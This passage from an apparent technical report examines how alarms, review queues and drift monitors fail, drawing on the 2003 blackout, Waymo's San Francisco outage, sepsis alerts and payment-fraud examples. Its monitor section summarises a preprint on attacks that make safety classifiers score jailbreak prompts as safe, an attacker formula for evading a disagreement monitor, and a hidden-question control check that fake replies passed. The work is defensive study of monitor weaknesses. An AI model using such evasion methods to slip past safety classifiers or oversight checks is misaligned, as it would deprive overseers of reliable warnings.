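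A second check, the state estimator at the regional coordinator, MISO, was out of action. This program tests whether meter readings are consistent with each other. Soon after noon, its residual test detected an ordinary fault, flagging a large mismatch because the program had no record that a line was out of service. An analyst corrected the problem but forgot to turn the program's automatic runs back on. After a colleague noticed the mistake, another missing line status prevented a good solution, and MISO did not have the program fully working again until 16:04, two minutes before the final collapse began.

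### Checks that failed along with what they checked

The blackout shows the common mechanism most clearly. The program that should have reported trouble was the program that had stopped, and no separate check watched it. In the other cases the dependence took different forms:

| Case | Warning that should have come | What it depended on | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla (under investigation) | Cameras degraded | Apparently the same cameras | The driver's view of the road |
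| 737 MAX | Vanes disagree | An optional display feature | The second vane |
| 2003 blackout | Line out of service | The stalled alarm program | Raw readings and phone calls |

In all three cases, evidence was available from other sources, but nothing linked it to the decision in time. These sources were also less independent than the table suggests. Drivers face the same sun as the cameras, and the people who received the phone calls had screens that contradicted what the callers said.

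One remedy is a regular signal whose absence sets off an alarm, but the failures it can detect depend on where it starts and ends. At FirstEnergy, a signal from the server would have continued from 14:14 to 14:41, because the server was still running while the alarm program was not. A test event sent every minute with the grid readings and expected on the operators' alarm list would have revealed the failure by about 14:15. The receiver that checks for the test event has to run on separate equipment, or it may stop as well. Treating silence as a fault can also create too many calls for help when one cause silences many devices, much as a power cut in San Francisco produced a surge of requests from Waymo's driverless taxis.

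The same test applies to crash records. A wrecked car may send nothing to the database, so another source, such as police reports or a missing daily message from the car, is needed before anyone can treat a lack of crash reports as evidence that no crash occurred.

### The successes missing from case files

Investigators start from failures, so their reports cannot show how often the same check worked. Suppose a detector of blinded cameras misses nine dangerous episodes, all of which end in crashes. The nine crash files would look the same whether the detector had faced 9,000 such episodes and caught 99.9% of them or faced 18 and caught half. NHTSA has asked Tesla for monthly mileage and detection counts that could help distinguish these cases. But its general reporting order does not require companies to supply mileage, so outsiders usually cannot calculate even a crash rate.

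Investigation files rarely include successes like the Lion Air flight that landed safely with a faulty angle-of-attack vane. That flight is included mainly because the same aircraft crashed the next morning. If mechanics had replaced the vane overnight, the flight might have remained a routine entry in a maintenance log.

The journalist Kevin Poulsen reported for SecurityFocus in 2004 that the alarm program had run for more than three million hours (over 340 years) at customers' sites without showing the fault, according to its maker, GE Energy. The figure comes from the vendor and counts only known failures, but if it is roughly right, an operator could have trusted a quiet alarm list for a whole career without being misled by this fault.

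## Field records of alert floods and overloaded human helpers

FirstEnergy's operators received no alarms when they needed them. An escalation rule can also fail when every trigger works, because it sends people more cases at once than they can answer in time.

### How a review queue overflows

A hypothetical system receives 10,000 cases an hour and has reviewers who can handle 250 an hour. It normally escalates 2% of cases, or 200 an hour, so the reviewers keep up. If the escalation rate rises to 6%, the reviewers receive 600 cases an hour and the backlog grows by 350 an hour. After two hours, 700 cases are waiting, and if reviewers take them in order, a new case waits 700 ÷ 250 = 2.8 hours.

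The backlog grows whenever the escalation rate is above 2.5%. Once the rate returns to 2%, the reviewers can clear only 50 backlogged cases an hour, so a backlog of 700 takes 14 hours. Seven eighths of the total waiting time comes after the surge has ended. An operator who wants to keep waits below 15 minutes has to act within about 11 minutes of the start of the surge.

What happens to the cases that reviewers can't reach depends on the default. Suppose the cases are payments, 20% of the escalated ones are fraudulent, and a missed fraud costs 100 and a review 5, as before:

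| Default for the overflow | Result of a two-hour surge |
|---|---|
| Wait | 700 payments are in the queue, which takes another 14 hours to clear |
| Stop | The gate refuses 700 payments, 560 of them legitimate |
| Allow | The gate releases 700 payments, 140 of them fraudulent, at a cost of 14,000 |

Reviewing those 700 payments would have cost 3,500, so allowing them is a bad default here. Allowing them would be a good default if a faulty data feed had lowered the scores of ordinary payments and only 2% of the overflow were fraudulent, because it would then cost 1,400. The operator can't tell from the scores alone which situation applies, and an attacker who lowers confidence to flood the queue would profit from a rule that allows the overflow.

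Waiting does the least damage when the waiting case doesn't block others. A car that stops in the middle of a junction to wait for an answer may hold up other cars that then need help too.

### Why staffing calculations miss the surge

If cases escalate independently, a capacity of 250 an hour is almost always enough. With 10,000 cases an hour and a 2% chance that each escalates, the hourly number averages 200, with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98) = 14. It exceeds 250 in about one hour in 4,000, or roughly twice a year, and then usually by only a few cases. A load of 600 is almost 29 standard deviations above the average, so it would practically never occur if escalations were independent.

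But all the cases go through the same software and often come from the same surroundings. If the escalations of any two cases have a correlation of *ρ*, the variance of the hourly number of escalations grows by a factor of 1 + 9,999*ρ*. A correlation of 0.001, far too weak to notice in any pair of cases, raises the standard deviation from 14 to 46. If the hourly numbers follow a bell curve, the reviewers then fall behind in about one hour in seven. A power cut or a faulty update creates a much stronger correlation while it lasts, and records from ordinary months don't show it.

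Hiring enough reviewers for 600 cases an hour would leave two thirds of them idle most of the time. But when cases share a cause, reviewers have to answer the same question in many of them. If the system can detect this, one human answer may settle hundreds of cases.

### Waymo in the San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and darkened many traffic lights. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes asks a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The assistant gives advice and does not drive. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and delayed some responses.

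Waymo (2026) stated in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) that the first signals went dark around noon and that its cars had no notable trouble for about five hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above usual, replies slowed, and some cars stood still at dark junctions while they waited. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026) quotes the city's mayor, who texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. Waymo suspended its service about nine minutes later.

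The five quiet hours before the sudden failure fit the behavior of a queue, which shows no problem until demand exceeds capacity. At a city hearing in March, Waymo attributed the pattern to increasing encounters with dark junctions as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. The sun also set shortly before 5 p.m., which may have made the junctions harder to judge, though Waymo has not named this as a cause.

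Public accounts of the numbers disagree, mostly because they confuse stops with cars. In its filing, Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, which can't be right if only 829 were there. SFCTA also wrote that people had to retrieve at least 63 cars. That figure fits the filing, in which Waymo reported that the car drove on by itself after over 96% of the stops. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall about their vehicles' actions* describes the 63 as cars stuck in junctions, but Waymo's count of retrievals includes cars parked out of the way.

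The number of stops is also a poor measure of how often the confirmation rule failed. It includes cars held up by traffic jams or waiting to merge, and leaves out every delay shorter than two minutes. Dividing 1,593 by 7,000 therefore does not give a failure rate for dark signals.

A modest number of stuck cars had serious consequences. According to SFCTA, Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters at two fires, including the substation fire. The city's emergency department called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Waymo told the hearing that the surge in requests from its cars had also slowed the hotline, which responders used to report stuck cars. The mayor got through by contacting the chief executive directly.

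Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 829 cars in the area had asked one question at once, and each answer took 30 seconds, the worldwide team would have needed about six minutes to answer them all, and the average car would have waited about three minutes. This is only an illustration, because Waymo has not published the number of requests or the response times. All seven companies covered by *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, refused to disclose how often their remote staff intervene.

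CBS News gives a different explanation, that the mobile network failed and the cars lost contact with their base. Lost connections may have stranded some cars, but they would not explain why people who telephoned Waymo also had to wait. Overloaded staff would explain those waits, and Waymo told the hearing that the system was overwhelmed. Tesla (2026) told the CPUC that its taxis completed every ride that day. Tesla is a competitor, and its cars had human drivers using driver assistance, but the example illustrates how the number of helpers grows with the number of cases when every car has a person in it.

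### Changes after the power cut

Waymo made two changes to its software. A sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights now triggers an internal alert, so staff can act sooner. Waymo can also mark a region as having a blackout, which gives the cars enough context to request help less often. A single update informs every car in the region, which probably helps more than a moderate increase in staff. But it also removes a human check from many crossings, so if someone marks the wrong area, every car there receives the same wrong information.

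A blackout marker does not help with surges that have other causes. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens of Waymo cars became stranded in heavy traffic after a fireworks display on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power and needed towing. No public evidence shows that a backlog of requests was to blame. The mayor then asked the state for tougher standards and wrote that manual overrides had reportedly not worked as designed, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Cyprus Mail's *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026) reports that Philip Koopman had called for proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake after the December power cut. An earthquake would be a harder test because it could disable signals,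 roads and mobile networks together.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official order (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The DMV began work on the rules in 2024, before the blackout, so they were not simply a response to it.

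The 30-second limit would have helped the dispatcher who spent 53 minutes on hold, but it does not apply to requests from the cars, which were the ones that backed up. The new reporting duty also leaves out most of the relevant events. Companies must report "immobilizations", which the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) describes as stops in a traffic lane that end only when someone retrieves the car or a human drives it. By that definition, about 1,530 of the 1,593 stops in December would not have to be reported. Companies do have to state whether several of their cars were immobilized at once, which is the right question for identifying a shared cause.

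An early version of SB 1246, a state senate bill, required one remote assistant or driver for every three passenger vehicles, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. For the 829 cars in the affected area, that would have meant about 276 people, nearly four times the number Waymo has on duty worldwide. Conklin (2026) reported in *Robotaxi bill strengthens emergency responses, empowers cities* that the bill was awaiting a vote in the Assembly in August. A fixed ratio guarantees capacity, but it makes a company pay for idle staff on ordinary days and doesn't let it reduce staff if its software requests help less often.

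In August one regulator, the CPUC, approved Waymo's expansion to the rest of the Bay Area and much of Southern California, as Maxwell (2026) reported in *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*. In November the DMV ordered the company off California's freeways, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to encounters with construction zones. According to a commentary by Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre at Stanford University, some robotaxis were blocking others, so assistants may have to free them in a particular order. That is difficult if the system handles each car as a separate case, and more staff may not solve the problem.

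### Sepsis alerts before and during COVID-19

Hospitals had the same problem five years earlier. Many American hospitals used a model from Epic, a medical-record software company, to alert staff to patients who might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues published an independent test of the model in *JAMA Internal Medicine*, using 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from 2018 and 2019. They set the alert threshold at a score of 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

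Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. The model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total, but caught only 843 of the sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33%. About 88% of the flagged patients did not have sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the local tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a fair criticism of the threshold, but the model also ranked patients poorly, which a new threshold can't correct.

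With each stay counted once, there were about 22 alerts a day, which a large hospital can handle. In a second paper that year, Wong and colleagues found that daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% when COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Each patient's alert had a separate medical reason, but the epidemic was the common cause. COVID-19 causes fever and fast breathing, which also occur in sepsis, and hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the patients who remained were sicker on average.

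The 24-hospital study counted alerts but did not establish how many were false. Some of the additional patients were certainly in danger. Staff at the University of Michigan nevertheless switched the model off in April 2020 because of spurious alerts, according to Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2021. Switching off an alert that supplements ordinary care is a reasonable default because nurses and doctors still watch for sepsis without it, but a hospital that had come to rely on the alerts would have been worse off.

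Both studies cover the original version of the model. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had overhauled it, advising hospitals to train the new version on their own patients and making it rely less on antibiotic orders. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so an alert based on that order gives the doctor little new information. The figures of 33% and 18% are therefore no guide to what hospitals should expect from the newer version. A hospital can find its own figures by running the model silently for some weeks and counting the alerts it would have produced.

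### Alarm fatigue

In a flood, willing reviewers don't have enough time. *Alarm fatigue* occurs when people have time to respond but stop doing so because they have learned that most alarms mean nothing. In the Michigan figures, seven in eight alerts were false, which suggests a greater risk of fatigue than of a flood.

Bedside monitors provide the best-known evidence. In 2014 Barbara Drew and colleagues reported on 77 intensive-care beds at a San Francisco hospital, where monitors sounded 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers checked 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 89% of them false. Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses at a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to a patient's alarms the more unnecessary alarms that patient's monitor had sounded in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so nurses may also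 have been slower for other reasons, such as knowing that a patient was stable. Ignoring a monitor that is nearly always wrong can be sensible, but nurses who do so can miss a real emergency.

The distinction matters because the remedies differ:

| | Flood | Alarm fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | More cases than reviewers can handle | A long run of false alarms |
| Typical sign | Unopened cases pile up while everyone is busy | Staff dismiss cases quickly or leave them although they have time |
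| More reviewers | Shorten the queue | Do little, because they see the same false alarms |
| Fewer false alarms | Free some time | Address the cause |

Reviewers who face a flood of 600 cases an hour may clear them all by giving each one less than half the usual time. The backlog then disappears from the dashboard, but the reviewers miss a larger share of frauds. An operator can check for this by adding a few cases with known answers to the queue and recording how long each one waits and whether the reviewer gets it right.

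## Tests of monitors that look for invalid scores

Cases with known answers show whether reviewers still give each case proper attention, but the scores that decide which cases reach those reviewers also need checking. A *monitor* is a separate check for signs that the scores can no longer be trusted. It has to raise an alarm early enough to limit losses, without raising so many false alarms that staff learn to ignore it. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (2023) points out that every detection requires a manual response, so operators need to be able to set an acceptable rate of false alarms in advance.

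### Comparing recent scores with a frozen reference

The simplest monitor stores scores from a period when the system worked well and compares recent scores with them. A common measure of the difference is the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic*. For any score *x*, let *F*(*x*) be the share of stored scores at or below *x*, and *G*(*x*) the same share among recent scores. The statistic is the largest gap between the two:

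*D* = maximum over all *x* of |*G*(*x*) − *F*(*x*)|

For the payment gate, the comparison might look like this:

| Score | Stored scores at or below it | Recent scores at or below it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2% | 4% | 0.02 |
| 0.90 | 8% | 16% | 0.08 |
| 0.949 | 10% | 22% | 0.12 |
| 0.98 | 60% | 64% | 0.04 |
| 1.00 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

If no other score has a larger gap, *D* is 0.12. With 100 stored and 100 recent scores, chance alone produces a *D* above 0.19 about 5% of the time, so 0.12 could easily be due to chance, even though the share of payments going to review has more than doubled. With 1,000 scores in each set, the 5% threshold falls to about 0.06, and 0.12 is clear evidence of a change.

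A large *D* does not prove that the scores are wrong, since the holiday month and the fraud wave had identical scores. Scores can also be wrong when *D* is small. In the earlier example of an attacker who raised the scores of frauds, at most 40 of 1,000 scores changed, so *D* could not exceed 0.04 and the test would have missed the attack even with the larger window.

The reference data also has to stay fixed. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (2026) explains that if new scores keep entering the reference data, scores from after a shift gradually come to look typical and the evidence of the shift weakens. The remedy it describes is to compare every new score with the same stored data and allow for that sample's limited size.

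### Tests that an operator can read at any time

The 5% limit applies to a single comparison. An operator who makes a new comparison every day for 30 days has about a 79% chance of at least one false alarm if the days are independent. *Sequential tests* avoid this problem because their false-alarm limit holds however often someone looks at the result. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the operator may also stop for any reason.

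One type of monitor works like a series of fair bets. Suppose 10% of payments normally go to review. The monitor starts with a balance of 1 and multiplies it by 1.9 for each payment that goes to review and by 0.9 for each one that passes. At the normal rate, the average multiplier is 0.1 × 1.9 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1, so the bet is fair. Ville's inequality then implies that the probability of the balance *ever* reaching 20 is at most 1 in 20. If the review rate doubles, the balance typically grows by about 4.5% per payment and reaches 20 after roughly 70 payments.

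A later shift takes longer to detect. During normal operation the balance usually shrinks, because many small losses offset a few large wins. After 1,000 ordinary payments it would typically be so low that the monitor would need about 760 payments to detect the same doubling. To avoid this, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe starting a new test at every point in time and raising an alarm when any of them does. The operator then has to accept an average time between false alarms instead of a limit on the chance of ever having one.

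For the bets to be fair, the ordinary rate must also be known and the cases must not influence one another. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) describes how a forecasting model's scores can depend on earlier ones, and how adapting the model while it runs can increase this dependence. At the payment gate, a concert going on sale may bring a thousand similar payments within minutes, which could violate the independence assumption without any fraud.

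### Score monitors on constructed shifts

In the single-author preprint *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) tested these methods on four classifiers that score how likely a language model prompt is to be harmful. Each of the 800 test streams contained 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a new kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety rules). The main monitor used the KS statistic to compare the latest 100 or 200 scores with a fixed reference. Leong set its alarm threshold by running it on 50 streams without a shift and taking a value near the top of the largest gaps they produced.

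The monitor raised an alarm in all 800 streams. In 694 of them (86.8%), the alarm came only after the shift began, and the monitor raised none on a matching stream without a shift. The other 106 failed because of false alarms. With the shorter window, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. Averages for combinations of classifier and shift ranged from about 24 to 94 prompts, and no classifier had the shortest average delay on every kind of shift.

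These shifts were easy to detect because all the traffic changed at once from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. A classifier that correctly gave the harmful prompts high scores would also have set off the alarm. Leong therefore describes the result as detection of a constructed change in scores, which is different from detecting a loss of accuracy. The false-alarm figures come partly from the prompts Leong used to set the thresholds. The current version of the preprint lists nineteen corrections, but rerunning all 800 streams with a repaired detector raised the number of successful detections only from 693 to 694.

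Small or gradual changes were much harder to detect. In a simulation where new prompts made up a constant share of the traffic, the KS monitor detected the change in at least 80% of streams only when that share was at least 20%, and it took about 365 prompts. CUSUM, which adds up small deviations over time, detected a share of 4% after about 930 prompts, but fraud is often rarer than that. CUSUM's false alarm rate is also uncertain. In one of two runs on mixed traffic, it raised false alarms on every stream, while in the other they hardly increased.

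The KS monitor also performed worse on mixed traffic. Leong combined harmless prompts from five sources, including computer code and creative writing, and scored them with one classifier, a fine-tuned version of the language model DeBERTa. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered it to 2.6%. An operator who sets the threshold on test data less varied than real traffic can therefore expect many false alarms in service.

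Sequential tests did not clearly improve on the simpler KS monitor. One betting test detected the shift in all 120 streams and raised no false alarms in 40 streams without a shift, but the KS monitor was faster on average (27.5 prompts against 35.7) when both had the same reference data. Another design, which ran 50 betting tests at once, kept false alarms at or below 1% with the same settings for all four classifiers, but it was far less sensitive on some of them. In one simulation where new prompts gradually rose to 20% of the traffic, it detected the change in only 13% of streams for the classifier Llama Guard, against 97% for the KS monitor.

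### A correction that silently does nothing

After an alarm, Leong's system tried to repair its conformal prediction sets, which should contain the true label 90% of the time. It trained a simple classifier to tell old prompts from new ones by their *embeddings*, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. It then gave more weight to old prompts that resembled the new ones and recalculated the cut-off.

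For three of the four safety classifiers, this correction failed without producing an error. The embeddings contained so many numbers that the simple classifier could separate old and new prompts perfectly. It found no old prompt that resembled the new ones, so every weight fell to the minimum the software allowed. Equal weights have the same effect as no reweighting. After the failed correction, Llama Guard's sets contained the true label for only 55.5% of the jailbreak prompts. Reducing each embedding to 32 numbers before the correction raised this to 88.5%.

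That repair needs more testing, because Leong measured the gain in coverage on only one type of shift and did not measure how often the sets contained both labels. If most sets did, the system would have restored its coverage by escalating most cases. The failure is easy to check for, because if the weights are all equal after an alarm, the correction has had no effect.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

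If scores are calibrated, an operator can use their average to estimate the system's current accuracy, instead of checking whether the scores have changed. In the first section's table of twenty payments, the average score was 0.74, which implies 14.8 legitimate payments, but only 12 were legitimate. The estimate is too high by 0.14, which equals the expected calibration error (ECE) because none of the scores were too low. Errors in opposite directions would partly cancel, making the estimate's error smaller than the ECE.

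Kivimäki and colleagues measured how closely the estimate's error follows the calibration error. They trained seven common types of model on synthetic data, recalibrated them, and then increased the share of difficult cases without changing the relation between inputs and labels. Each estimate used a batch of 500 cases. The table shows four of the models in the harder of two test settings.

| Model | Accuracy before shift | Accuracy after | Calibration error after | Average error of the estimate |
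|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 92.0% | 87.0% | 0.8% | 1.0 points |
| Random forest | 90.6% | 84.4% | 4.1% | 1.5 points |
| Naive Bayes | 80.1% | 51.8% | 16.2% | 15.4 points |
| Logistic regression | 80.1% | 51.8% | 27.2% | 26.8 points |

Across all models and degrees of shift, the correlation between calibration error and estimation error was 0.98 in one setting and 0.99 in the other. For logistic regression, the estimate must have stayed at about 79% while the model did little better than a coin toss. An operator would have seen the estimate drop by one or two points and probably put it down to chance.

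The method worked well for XGBoost because its scores stayed calibrated, but without outcome data an operator can't tell whether a model is more like the one in the first row of the table or the one in the last. Kivimäki and colleagues advise using such estimates only where the relation between inputs and labels is expected to stay the same, and adding a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) adds that a change in population and faulty data can occur at the same time.

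An attacker who raises the scores of fraudulent payments also raises the average confidence, so the monitor's estimate shows an improvement while the gate passes more fraud.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (2024), from researchers at JPMorgan, uses a second model to estimate errors and adjusts the alarm threshold to allow for mistakes in those estimates. It reports good control of false alarms on real datasets, even when the error estimates are imperfect. That makes the method more practical, but it would still miss a new type of fraud that the error model also fails to recognise.

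### Disagreement between independent models

A second model can provide evidence that the first one lacks. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) observes that estimates based only on a model's own outputs inherit its biases, which grow under a shift. It combines the model's predictions with those of a large general-purpose model and estimates accuracy from how well the original model agrees with the combination. Disagreement can also serve as an alarm for individual cases:

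1. Score ordinary cases with both models and record the gap between their scores.
2. Choose a limit that only a small share of those gaps exceed.
3. Score each new case with both models and flag it if the gap is above the limit.

Leong's tests show why this can help against an attacker. In one experiment, text added to 22 harmful prompts made the DeBERTa classifier score them as safe. A monitor of that classifier's own scores missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because the attacked prompts scored like ordinary harmless ones. The same prompts raised Llama Guard's scores enough to set off its monitor in 14 of 40 runs.

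Comparing the two classifiers case by case worked better. After attacks on 100 prompts, DeBERTa scored 49 as safe. With the limit on disagreement set so that 5% of clean inputs exceeded it, disagreement with Llama Guard flagged 37 of the 49 (75.5%). Disagreement with a second classifier from DeBERTa's family flagged 46, and using both flagged 48. Llama Guard flagged only six of 49 when random text of the same length was added, so it was mostly reacting to the attack rather than to gibberish.

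In a separate test with two general-purpose language models, disagreement flagged only one of 50 harmful prompts. The models rarely disagreed because both judged the content harmful despite the attack, with average scores of 0.81 and 0.78. Disagreement also fails to flag a case that both models wrongly judge to be safe, and then nobody reviews it. Two fraud models trained on the same past cases are likely to share many such mistakes.

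An attacker who knows about the second model may be able to fool both. When Leong's attack targeted two related classifiers at once, with full access to both, both scored 11 of 20 prompts as safe. Some of those 11 had looked safe from the start, but the attack succeeded on six of the 13 prompts that both classifiers had first scored as harmful.

A more cautious attacker tries to avoid disagreement as well. Let *a* be the target's score for harm and *b* the second model's. Leong's attacker tried to minimise

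*a* + *λ*(*b* − *a*)²,

where *λ* determines how much the attacker cares about the gap. If the second model stays at *b* = 1, the minimum is at *a* = 1 − 1/(2*λ*). With *λ* = 2 that is 0.75, still high enough for the target to block the prompt. Many attacks did stall near this value. The target blocked 14 of 20 prompts in one pair of classifiers but only three of ten in another. An attacker can also choose a different formula, so the stall offers no general protection.

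### Tracking errors as outcomes arrive

Outcomes avoid the guesswork. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test that looks for an increase in errors and ignores shifts that do no harm:

1. On labelled data from before deployment, compute a cautious upper limit on the system's original error rate.
2. Choose a tolerance, such as one percentage point.
3. As outcomes arrive, compute a cautious lower limit on the current error rate that remains valid however often the operator looks.
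4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerance.

If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, the chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. The test requires no assumption about the kind of shift and allows the new cases to keep changing. It can track calibration through measures such as the Brier score, and it allows outcomes to arrive late or in batches.

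Late outcomes still delay the alarm. Suppose the gate passes 1,000 payments a day and their fraud rate rises from 2% to 8.4%, as in the fraud-wave month. If outcomes take 30 days, the gate passes about 1,920 additional frauds before the first of them is discovered. The test then needs enough outcomes to distinguish the rise from chance.

When the test tracks the average error since launch, a long period with few errors adds a further delay. If the error rate is 1% for a year and then jumps to 3%, the average takes another four months to reach 1.5%. Starting new tests regularly avoids most of this delay. Investigating a random sample of payments immediately also helps, but takes staff time.

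*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) proposes monitoring medical systems in two stages. The hospital first tests whether the patients, the diagnoses or the relation between them has changed, and tests for a fall in performance only if it finds a change. This can save work, but if the first stage misses a change, the hospital doesn't run the second test.

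### Checking that the monitor still works

A monitor can fail as silently as the system it monitors. Leong asked language models to rate prompts from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Some of the models reason in hidden text before they answer, and that text counts towards the reply's token limit. With a limit of 16 tokens, three of them (o3, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro) returned no valid score in 100 attempts each, because they used all the tokens on reasoning and returned an empty reply.

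Leong's software read each empty reply as 1, so the models appeared to rate everything as harmful. Software that read empty replies as 0 would have let every harmful prompt through. With a limit of 500 tokens, the same models gave valid scores in 99% to 100% of attempts and separated harmful prompts from harmless ones perfectly. All three models are older, so the exact token limits may not apply to current ones. The software mistake could occur with any model.

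An operator who tested only simple prompts could miss this problem and conclude that the monitor worked. For o3, Leong estimated that a limit of 59 tokens would produce valid scores for about 90% of simple harmless prompts. The curve fitted to harmful prompts with added attack text implies only about 6% at the same limit. Those prompts were also longer, so harmfulness may not be the reason for the difference.

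Three kinds of check can detect these failures. One is a *heartbeat*, a regular signal from the monitor, which could have revealed FirstEnergy's alarm failure. If the monitor sends a signal every minute and 1% are lost at random, an alarm set to go off after one missing signal would go off falsely about 14 times a day. Waiting for three missing signals in a row reduces this to about once every two years but delays detection by a few minutes. A language model that returned empty replies on time would still pass this check.

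*Known test cases* check the output. A bank can send its gate artificial payments, some that the gate should pass and some that it should stop, marked so that no money moves. If a fault lets through a tenth of the frauds the gate normally stops, 20 fraudulent test payments have an 88% chance of revealing it. Both kinds of test are necessary. For example, a harmless test prompt would reveal that software treats empty replies as harmful, but it would take a harmful prompt to reveal that software treats them as safe.

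The bank also has to check the answers properly. Leong tested a related idea by hiding secret factual questions in conversations with language models, to see whether an attacker had taken control. Fake replies passed in all 150 such sessions with GPT-5.1 and in 80 of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. They passed because the scoring program gave 0.7 to any reply that was neither empty nor a refusal, whether or not it was correct, so changing the questions regularly could not have helped.

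*Missing-data alarms* compare the number of records with the number expected. At the payment gate, every incoming payment should produce one valid score and one logged decision, and the share of empty fields should stay near its usual level. The same check can apply to outcomes. If a bank normally receives 30 chargebacks a day, a day with none almost certainly means that a program has stopped. If it normally receives three, a day with none will occur by chance about once every three weeks, so the bank should wait for several such days in a row before raising an alarm.

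### How the monitors compare

| Monitor | What it detects | What it misses | Typical delay | How an informed attacker can evade it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score comparison | Changes in the overall mix of scores | Wrong answers with ordinary scores | About 40 cases for a complete change, hundreds for a partial one | Change few scores, or change them slowly |
| Average confidence | Lower accuracy, if scores stay calibrated | Overconfident errors | One batch of cases | Raise the scores of wrong answers |
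| Disagreement | Errors that only one model makes | Errors that both models share | None beyond the second model's running time | Mislead both models |
| Outcomes | Actual increases in errors | Cases whose outcomes never arrive | Days to months | Finish before the outcomes arrive |
| Heartbeats, test cases and missing-data alarms | Stopped programs and known faults | New kinds of error | Minutes to days | Recognise the test cases, or leave the software running normally |

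A sequential test can make the false-alarm rate of several of these monitors easier to control, but cannot add information that their inputs lack.

False alarms from the two methods also create different amounts of work. A false alarm from a score comparison may take an engineer a few hours, while disagreement between models sends individual cases to reviewers. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases an hour, the reviewers had room for only 50 more. A disagreement limit that 5% of ordinary cases exceed would add up to 500 an hour. In Leong's tests of language models as the second model, GPT-4o-mini flagged 41 of the 49 prompts that had fooled DeBERTa and only seven of 1,000 harmless ones. Even that rate of false alarms would add about 70 cases an hour and overload the queue. When the prompts were in Spanish, GPT-4o-mini detected fewer of the attacks, 31 of 49.

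Random audits are harder to evade than any fixed rule, because an attacker can't predict which cases the operator will check. If a bank immediately investigates a random 1% of the payments its gate passes, a thief who makes 200 payments has about an 87% chance of having at least one investigated. One fraud won't trigger a statistical alarm, but an investigator who recognises a new method can search for the thief's other payments.

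## Fallback designs and how well they have been tested

A *fallback* is how the system handles payments that arrive after monitors or audits show that a gate's scores are no longer valid.

Suppose the payment gate loses the database that supplies the age of each customer's account. As in the earlier example of a missing field, a fifth of payments normally have a bad value and a 30% chance of fraud, while the rest have a 2% chance. Of 1,000 payments an hour, the gate usually passes 800 and sends 200 to reviewers, who can handle up to 400. A missed fraud still costs 100 on average, but now it costs 40 on a small payment and 190 on a large one. Each hour there are 600 small payments and 400 large ones, and fraud is equally common in both groups.

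A normal hour costs 2,600: 1,600 for the 16 frauds that pass and 1,000 for reviews. Without the database, every payment has the same 7.6% chance of fraud. If the software fills in the typical value, the gate gives every payment a score of 0.98 and passes all 76 frauds, which costs 7,600 an hour.

### An explicit "invalid" state

A fallback cannot start if the software hides the loss of a valid score. Software can report the loss with an *invalid state*, a separate value such as "no valid score" that programs never treat as an ordinary number. Each program that receives this value needs its own instruction for handling it.

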